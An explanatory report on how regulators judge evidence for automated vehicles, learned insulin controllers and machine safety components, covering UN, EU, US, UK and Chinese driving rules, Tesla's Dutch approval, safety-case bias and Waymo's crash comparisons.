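Under new UN rules, a manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its automated vehicle drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The European Union adds numerical limits, while the United States leaves most of the judgement to the manufacturer. Unlike the aviation authorities, none of them keeps learned policies out of safety-critical roles. Driverless taxis are already in service, and China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

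### Two instruments with the same requirements

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. It put the same requirements into two instruments because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on type approval, which means that an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. If one member approves a type, the others accept the approval without further checks. More than half of the 62 members voted on the regulation, all in favour. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Its members write the requirements into their own law and do not have to accept each other's approvals.

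The Regulation should enter into force at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the members on 30 July, and they adopt it automatically after six months unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13 countries, object. The Global Technical Regulation already exists, but it binds nobody until a country acts on it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of it, and a member that finds it cannot explains why in writing.

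Both instruments cover only systems that perform the whole driving task, not driver assistance. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two classes of these systems, which differ in whether they rely on a person to take over when asked. If nobody takes over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The rules contain few fixed tests. Their drafters told the forum that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). (UNECE is the UN commission that runs the forum.)

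A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and dealing with hazards, from the first design until the last vehicle leaves service. Auditors might ask who can take a fleet off the road after a crash, and how fast. A good audit result suggests that the company will act on hazards it notices, but it can't show that the company will notice a hazard that occurs once in ten million hours.

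The safety case is the argument that the vehicle itself is safe. Suppose the main claim is that a car avoids every pedestrian a careful driver would avoid. The manufacturer might divide this into claims that the sensors detect pedestrians in time, the planner yields to them and the brakes respond, and then give evidence for each. Evidence for each part may still not support the main claim. If engineers tested the planner with clean, steady detections, their results may not hold for the late, flickering detections the sensors produce at night.

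The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. For example, a manufacturer could perform the same 50 emergency stops on a track and in its simulator, and compare the stopping distances. A close match would support the simulator's model of the brakes on that surface, but not its model of how pedestrians behave. The authority can then run its own tests to confirm some of the manufacturer's results.

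After approval, the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-relevant data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has proposed also monitoring their precursors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the Commission tested several indicators on US recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its "area under the curve" was 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time.

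That is a good score, but most alarms would still be false. Suppose the indicator flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. Then only one flagged stretch in 25,000 ends in a crash. A rise in the number of flagged stretches after a software update could still be a useful warning. But a learned planner that fails to detect a pedestrian may keep a perfect distance from the car ahead until it hits him, and an indicator based on that distance would not flag the failure.

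In October 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that still have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. A workshop chaired by Canada, France and Japan has begun to discuss how to apply the rules.

### The competent and careful driver

The average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated grows from 275 million miles without a death to 550 million.

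The rules treat the careful driver as a general concept. A proposed amendment in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply this concept, with allowance for national differences. It would not presume that any one approach is better. One manufacturer might model a reference driver with a fixed reaction time and check that its car avoids every crash the model avoids. Another might list the behaviours of a careful driver, such as keeping a safe gap, and show that its car has them. Manufacturers who use data on real drivers have to select and interpret it appropriately.

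The choice of driver model can decide whether a crash counts against the car. Suppose another car cuts in ahead, the gap is closing at 50 km/h, and a collision is 1.9 seconds away. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 1.68 seconds to avoid the crash, while one who reacts in 1.2 seconds needs 2.13 seconds and would crash. A manufacturer that uses the slower driver as its model can therefore class this crash as unavoidable.

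Writing one model into the law has its own problems. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both in simulations of 38 real near-crashes where another vehicle cut in. One model was less careful than the real drivers, generally braking later and crashing in three cases that they had escaped. The other may have been too careful, since it braked much earlier than they did, possibly in response to harmless sideways movements.

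Letting manufacturers choose how to meet a requirement avoids writing a flawed model into law, but makes the assessor's work harder because two manufacturers can use different standards. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance. The Regulation will probably be in force about two months earlier, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

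### The European Union's numbers

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Like the UN rules, Regulation 2022/1426 requires an audited safety management system and in-service reports, but it also includes numerical values.

Manufacturers have to set an acceptance criterion for total risk. A note in the Regulation gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

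Showing this rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. Manufacturers may register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years. The 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States could drive that many hours in a year, but they belong to several companies and run different driving policies. A manufacturer therefore has to use simulation and argument to support the rate before launch.

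Early experience in service also gives little evidence of whether a type meets the criterion. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles of a type that exactly meets it would still have a 42% chance of causing at least one death in its first year. The criterion's strength is that it covers every hazard, listed or not, so a manufacturer cannot meet it just by passing known tests.

The Regulation's other numbers apply to particular scenarios. For a cut-in, let $v$ be the speed at which the gap is closing once the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

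$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, which the Regulation takes as 6 m/s² for an ordinary car, $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance $v^2/2\beta$ divided by $v$, which gives a time. The brakes average about half their full force while they build up, so that period adds $\tau/2$.

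At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, this gives

$$\frac{13.9}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 \text{ s}.$$

| Closing speed | Shortest time to collision the car must survive | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 19.5 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.10 s | 46.7 m |

Both model drivers above would crash at 1.41 seconds, so here the EU expects more of a machine than of a human. The limit is also precise enough to serve as the specification for a closed-loop proof, whereas "competent and careful" would first have to be turned into equations.

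Passing this test is weak evidence about anything else. Even for the cut-in, ten track runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. The formula also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed and that the road has good grip. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car would need 1.99 seconds. A planner that handles every cut-in may still drive into a ladder that falls off a van if no test scenario includes one.

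In March 2026 the EU lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. In return, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid colliding with anything that is in its path or cuts into it, with no exception for late cut-ins. At that speed, a car with the brakes assumed above stops within 8 m, so stopping is nearly always a safe option.

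In the valet parking tests, testers place a "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, at the top and bottom of a ramp, and in a parking space. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The definition contains no minimum size, so if a system can't detect a crawling child, its manufacturer could specify something larger. The approval authority can object, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios.

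### Standards behind a safety case

Authorities leave much of the method to industry standards. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the argument must address, and developers generally have to justify leaving one out. It also requires an independent assessment, but does not set a minimum level of driving performance. The list can remind engineers of a hazard they forgot, but only if the list includes it.

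ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed chip. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Developers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk from known conditions, and test for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for learned components, including how to set their safety requirements, manage their data and monitor them in use.

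The three standards complement each other, for example when a car must detect a pedestrian in dark clothing on a rainy night. Under ISO 21448, engineers would identify the rain and dark clothing as a trigger for missed detections. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they would limit how often the network may miss such pedestrians and check that the training and test data contain enough of them. Under UL 4600, an independent assessor would check whether that limit supports the claim that the car is safe at night.

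*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that collecting the documents these standards call for used to be enough for driver assistance but is not enough for automated driving, and proposes that manufacturers build the safety argument during design. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives guidance for this kind of work, but it exempts systems that were already in development when it came out.

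Driving networks that accept instructions in ordinary language also need new safety arguments, because a passenger could tell the car to go through a red light. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends the usual hazard analysis to such instructions and builds an example safety case for SimLingo, one of these networks.

### The United States, Britain and China

In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well an automated system has to drive.

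The US delegation voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, supported the regulation's focus on performance. But federal rules still do not require American manufacturers to submit a safety case. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

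States decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A second state agency licenses paid rides. A 2025 Texas law requires commercial driverless vehicles to have state authorisation, which is based largely on the company's own written statements. Requirements for the same driving policy can therefore differ between states.

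Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to the UN approach. The government can authorise only vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, but pilot taxi and bus services can start earlier under separate permits.

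China relies more on common tests. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which rely on a person to take over when asked, and Level 4 systems, which do not. If the person fails to respond, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

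According to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), the Chinese standard contains the technical core of the Global Technical Regulation and adds a uniform set of test scenarios. The shared scenarios let the authority compare two manufacturers' cars directly. But developers can train a policy on the published scenarios, and a pass then shows less about how the policy handles other situations.

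### Retrained planners and end-to-end networks

Regulated driving systems do not learn on the road. Under the UN rules, retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before the authority reassesses it. The manufacturer then distributes the new version as a controlled software update under UN Regulation No. 156, which requires the manufacturer to check whether an update affects anything the approval covers. Retraining a driving policy nearly always affects something the approval covers.

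It is less clear how much evidence a new version needs. Running it through 10,000 stored scenarios is easy in simulation, and passing all of them puts its failure rate in such scenarios below 3 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues' calculation showed that monthly updates leave too little time to test each version on the road.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit a company's "AI management system", which covers how it handles data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, so that they would not have to approve each updated model again. This would suit frequent retraining, but like the process evidence used in aviation, it would not show how a new version handles rare situations.

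End-to-end planners make reassessment harder because a single network turns camera images into driving decisions, with no separate perception and planning results for engineers to check. In the same month Japan told the UN drafting group that it is hard to see how such systems reach their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

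### What the Dutch authority accepted from Tesla

European authorities have accepted one learned driving system, Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)", but only with a driver in charge. The system, which Tesla has described as an end-to-end neural network, steers, turns and accelerates while the driver watches the road. UN Regulation No. 171 covers this type of driver assistance, and the United Nations says that under it drivers "always remain responsible" for controlling the vehicle.

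Because the existing rules don't cover everything the system does, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which lets one country provisionally approve a new technology on its own territory. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave this provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of trials on test tracks and public roads, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026). RDW says the system can improve road safety if drivers use it correctly.

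RDW does not plan to publish the details of its tests, because the rules prevent it from releasing commercially sensitive information. Outsiders therefore can't check which scenarios the trials covered, how often a driver had to step in, or what result would have led to a refusal. Other European authorities can ask RDW about the evidence in private.

The approval also depends on the driver. Suppose the system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 hours and drivers catch 99% of these mistakes, leaving one accident per million hours. Drivers may catch a smaller share as mistakes become rarer and they stop expecting them. If they caught only 90%, there would be ten times as many accidents with the same software.

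In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the system may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h and shortens the braking distance, at a deceleration of 6 m/s², from 36 m to 19 m. Deciding whether a car should ever drive at 75 km/h in such a zone is part of validation rather than verification.

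A committee of EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval requires support from 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. If the committee refuses, individual countries can still allow the system provisionally.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want the authority to accept it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook the rest. She thought engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

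The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people responsible for it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe.

A convincing safety case can be weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the systems manufacturers submit are safe enough, and that manufacturers can write a convincing case for 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to only 54%. If a critical reviewer rejects 70% of the unsafe systems that have convincing cases and 10% of the safe ones, the probability for those that remain is 78%.

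Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy is better review. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and centred on risk, and did not recommend abolishing them. Some engineers now write down each reason a claim might be false, called a defeater, and must answer it before relying on the claim. Fixed tests do not remove the bias either, since a manufacturer can tune its system to pass them.

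The UN rules give some protection against a manufacturer's optimism, because the authority audits the company and can run its own tests. In-service reports may be the best check, since the manufacturer can't choose what happens on the road. But the manufacturer collects the data, and evidence against a claim of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour accumulates slowly, after the public has been exposed to the risk.

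Researchers could measure how well assessors find flaws in safety cases by planting known errors in a set of cases and counting how many the assessors catch. Zhou and colleagues tested verification tools in a similar way, by planting violations in networks.

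## What evidence do medical and industrial regulators ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks the maker of an automated insulin controller for clinical data, usually from a trial that can measure the average benefit. For hazards too rare to appear in a trial, the FDA relies on design limits, alarms and reports after approval. The main safety standard for industrial process plants does not cover neural networks for safety functions. From January 2027, EU law will require an outside body to assess machine safety components that change their own behaviour through machine learning.

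### How an insulin controller works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor worn on the skin, an insulin pump, and a controller that sets the dose.

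FDA authorised Control-IQ, an insulin-dosing controller, in December 2019. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and can adjust the background flow of insulin every five minutes, according to *Control-IQ Technology* (2019), Innolitics' copy of FDA's review. It normally aims for 112.5 to 160 mg/dL and can add a correction dose, but the user still has to request insulin for meals. Approved controllers usually plan with a model of the body, react to the glucose error and its trend, or apply graded rules, according to *Closed-loop therapy*. There seems to be no public record of FDA authorising a neural network to set insulin doses.

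A textbook model shows why the problem is hard. If $G$ is glucose and $X$ is the current effect of insulin, then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(p_1 + X)\,G + p_1 G_b + \frac{R}{V},$$

where $G_b$ is the patient's baseline glucose, $R$ is the rate at which glucose arrives from food, $V$ is the volume it spreads through, and $p_1$ differs between patients. The controller receives only a noisy, delayed reading of $G$. It has to infer $X$ and $R$, and exercise or illness can change how strongly insulin acts. It also can't take insulin back. If it gives too much, all it can do is stop the pump and warn the patient to eat.

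A wrong reading can therefore be dangerous even if the controller works as designed. In its review of another controller, Omnipod 5, the FDA warns that the drug hydroxyurea can make the sensor read too high. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 200 when the true value is 120. A correction from 200 to 120 takes 1.6 units, which would lower the true value to 40. Trials typically count anything below 70 as low and below 54 as seriously low.

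### Three hundred virtual patients

In 2008 the FDA accepted UVA/Padova, a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal trials of closed-loop insulin controllers. Developers could then go from simulation to studies in people, which the simulator does not replace.

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how Kovatchev and colleagues created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). They drew each patient's parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator models the stomach, gut, glucose and insulin, and adds sensor and pump errors. Unlike animal tests, it can represent a wide range of human patients. It simulates a day of closed-loop control in less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

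The simulated glucose levels agreed with measurements from people, but the first version of the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia, the main hazard when a controller gives too much insulin. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that the 2013 version changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Researchers then compared this version with glucose records from a clinical trial.

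Both versions of the simulator still modelled the same response to a meal at any time of day. A 2017 version added daily changes in insulin sensitivity, and *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that its glucose curves closely matched sensor data from real patients. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator still left out physical activity in 2022. Exercise can cause hypoglycaemia, so a controller could pass every simulated test and still give a patient too much insulin during exercise.

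Running a simulator for longer does not add new kinds of patient. A million simulated days would take at most 23 days on one computer, but they would still cover the same 300 virtual patients. By the rule of three, a trait found in 3% of adults has about a 5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, and rarer traits are more likely to be absent. Drawing more patients cannot add a trait that the simulator's equations leave out.

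Simulation is better suited to testing known faults that would be unethical to cause in a person. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and unannounced meals as examples. Simulated tests can show how a controller responds to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs.

### The special controls

Control-IQ's authorisation created a new category, the interoperable automated glycaemic controller. "Interoperable" means that it works with separately cleared sensors and pumps. FDA placed the category in class II, its middle risk class, and set requirements called special controls. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) matches them to hazards, including these:

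| Hazard | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose | clinical data from the intended patients, software tests and a training plan |
| Unsuitable sensor or pump | performance specifications and, normally, use only with cleared devices |
| Lost communication | tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption |
| Hidden software faults | software validation and tests of the risk controls |
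| User error | a study showing that intended users can operate it safely |
| Malfunction with an unclear cause | a stored record of commands, alarms, faults and lost connections |

The maker must also trace every hazard to a control and show that the control works in the final design. This tracing can work for a neural network, unlike the tracing from requirements to code in conventional aviation software. For example, a maker could trace an insulin overdose to a hard dose limit enforced outside the network, and test that limit separately.

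After 20 minutes without a sensor reading, Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preprogrammed background dose, according to a summary republished by Innolitics. This limit protects the patient from a controller that keeps acting on an old high reading. It does not help if the sensor keeps sending wrong values, because the controller still receives data.

The special controls set no maximum failure rate. They require data and measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and don't mention machine learning. Later manufacturers can get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A learned controller could in principle get clearance this way, unless its technology raises different questions of safety.

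### Agreeing on updates in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022, US law has also let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the maker can make the planned changes without another submission. FDA's guidance applies this to AI software, including models that makers intend to retrain.

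A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a learned insulin controller, the description might allow retraining on new data for the same patients, with the same inputs. The protocol might require that the new network never exceed a fixed dose limit or increase the time virtual patients spend with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL. If a network failed either test, the maker could not install it.

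An approved plan can be far more modest. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the database entry for a newer version of the controller, lists an authorised plan. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2025), a copy of the decision summary, shows that this plan covers only changes to the user guides when FDA clears another compatible pump, not changes to the dosing algorithm.

Regulators can require new evidence for a new group of patients even if the software stays the same. In April 2026 the FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, based on a trial that enrolled 91 women. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026) reports that the algorithm was not designed for pregnancy. The trial therefore tested the controller under a distribution shift in the patients. The participants mostly used its sleep mode, which has a narrower target, and generally moved to more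 aggressive insulin settings as the pregnancy progressed.

Retraining a network poses the reverse difficulty, because the policy changes while the patients stay the same. A plan lets FDA review the tests before anyone knows what the new network will do, so the protection depends on how good those tests are. If the tests use the same 300 virtual patients each time, developers may also choose networks that suit those patients particularly well.

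### Trials of neural-network controllers

One reason to use a learned controller for insulin delivery is to free patients from announcing meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrates they eat or forget to enter them. AIDANET is designed to work without these entries. In April 2026 researchers were recruiting 40 adults to try it at home, according to Decentrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*.

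The newest published trial, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), tested a version of AIDANET that uses a small neural network in six adults. An earlier trial tested the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), a network trained to copy an existing controller. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists 15 participants. In both trials, each person used both the network and the comparison treatment, in random order. The table also includes the main Control-IQ trial, whose algorithm is not a neural network. "In range" means a glucose level of 70 to 180 mg/dL.

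| Controller | People using it | Time each | Time in range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDANET | 6 | 7 days | 66% | 63% with usual care |
| NAP | 15 | 20 hours | 86% | 87% with the original controller |
| Control-IQ | 112 | 6 months | 71% | 59% with a sensor and an unautomated pump |

The trials used different comparisons and settings, so the rows can't be used to tell which controller is best. Participants spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with AIDANET and 0.9% in usual care, but six people are too few to show whether that increase was real. No serious adverse events occurred in 42 days of use, but by the rule of three, this only suggests that they happen less than about once every two weeks.

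The networks copied their original algorithms closely. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that NAP's developers trained it on about 4.5 million simulated days. Given the same inputs, its dose rate differed from the original's by 0.031 units per hour on average. For AIDANET, 99% of the small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. But a controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about three a day could differ by more, and the 99% figure doesn't show by how much. The network and the original agreed whenever glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

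A network verifier might be able to prove, for example, that the network never orders more than a stated dose when the reading is below 100 mg/dL. The special controls don't require such a proof, and it would not protect a patient whose sensor reads 200 when the true value is 80.

Other systems use a network for only some tasks. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a network that detects meals and recommends an insulin dose. It detected 83% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began, but about one in six detections was false, which can lead to a dose of insulin for a meal the patient did not eat.

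Another trial used a network as a guard that suspended insulin when it predicted low glucose. Rodrigues and colleagues note that both systems in the trial had the same guard, so comparing them could not show how much the guard helped. Research on reinforcement learning is often at an earlier stage. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested its controller on 20 simulated patients.

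### Average benefit and rare harm

A few hundred people are enough to measure average glucose control, because every participant provides data all day. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials totaling 786 people. Automated delivery increased time in the normal glucose range by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 27).

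Severe events are much harder to measure. In the main Control-IQ trial, nobody using the controller had severe hypoglycaemia, and one person developed ketoacidosis after the tube delivering insulin failed. The 112 users used the controller for a combined 56 years, so by the rule of three the trial supports a rate of severe hypoglycaemia below about 5 per 100 user-years. If the controller killed one user in 10,000 each year, a trial of this size would have only a 0.6% chance of including a death.

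Makers sometimes compare their results with patient registries to make up for the lack of a control group. In a 13-week study of Control-IQ+ with a faster insulin, 3 of 179 participants (1.7%) had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with 6.1% over three months in a US registry. The registry counted only seizures or loss of consciousness, and by that definition the study's rate was 0.6%. But the participants had already used the controller for at least three months, and the study excluded anyone with more than one recent severe episode, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

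On the day FDA authorised the insulin controller Control-IQ, it ordered a study of the controller in everyday use. In 2020 it had the study extended to children aged 6 to 13, and the events tracked included severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2020). Showing that the controller causes fewer than 1 death per 10,000 users per year would take 30,000 user-years without such a death. With 100,000 users, that would take less than four months, provided that investigators find every death the controller causes and identify its cause. The stored record helps, but if the sensor read too high, the dose may look reasonable because the recorded glucose level is wrong.

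### Process plants and machinery

Chemical plants usually separate everyday control from safety. One controller keeps a reactor at the right temperature, and a separate safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down if the temperature passes a limit. Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such safety systems, does not address the use of neural networks in them.

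A plant could still use a learned controller for everyday operation. But each time the controller lets a reactor overheat, the shutdown system has to work, and like any guard, it could fail. The operator therefore needs evidence about the controller too, even if the controller has no safety function.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. A self-evolving safety system built into a machine also needs independent assessment, but the assessment covers only that system.

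The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system not take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, a limit that a conventional guard can enforce. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Such a network is easier to test than one that keeps changing, but its weights are just as hard to inspect.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI components by their role in safety and by how well existing methods can assure them. Existing safety standards are enough for the easiest class to assure, developers need additional methods for the middle class, and no known set of methods is enough for the hardest. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, and a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is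 meant to go further.

A companion series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks. Fink and colleagues report that this newer series recommends formal methods for high-risk systems. Researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, have already applied such methods to a neural controller for a cooling tower. To check whether the tower's fans could reach a given range of speeds, they had a verifier try to prove that every input gives a speed outside that range. A counterexample shows that the network can command a speed in the range, but whether the real fans reach it depends on the plant.

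## Has the accepted evidence predicted behaviour in rare hazards?

The accepted evidence has predicted performance on ordinary crashes, at least for Waymo, the driverless taxi company with the largest public record. Waymo releases its software based on a safety case, and its cars have since injured people much less often than human drivers do in the same cities. The evidence has predicted behaviour in rare hazards less well. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and a car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian along the road. These failures became known only after the cars were in public use.

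### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The self-driving car company Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. It takes its crash data from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. It counts every crash in which one of its cars, moving or stopped, made contact with another road user or object, whoever was at fault, unless the car was properly parked.

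The human figures come from police records and traffic data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights each district by how much Waymo's cars drive there. It compares crashes at several levels of severity, including any injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. About a third of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for the "any injury" level. It does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or for serious injuries and deaths.

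Waymo's rate counts crashed Waymo cars per mile, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles per mile. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, applied this method to 56.7 million miles in a 2025 paper. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (95% interval: 39% to 99%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reviews this work and notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

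### Three serious crashes

Waymo (2026) later reported 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, through March 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the difference as 45 crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo had about three. The 95% interval for the long-run average, given a count of three, is 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% interval for the reduction is 82% to 99%.

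Waymo's own page gave 47 fewer crashes for the same period, which also implies three. The same calculation works for the updates before and after it.

| Data up to | Reduction | Fewer serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92% | 35 | 38 | 3 | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 94% | 47 | 50 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% |

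The last row covers 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures for each city confirm the count of three serious crashes, since they imply one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. The reduction rose from 92% to 95% because the cars drove more miles without a fourth serious crash.

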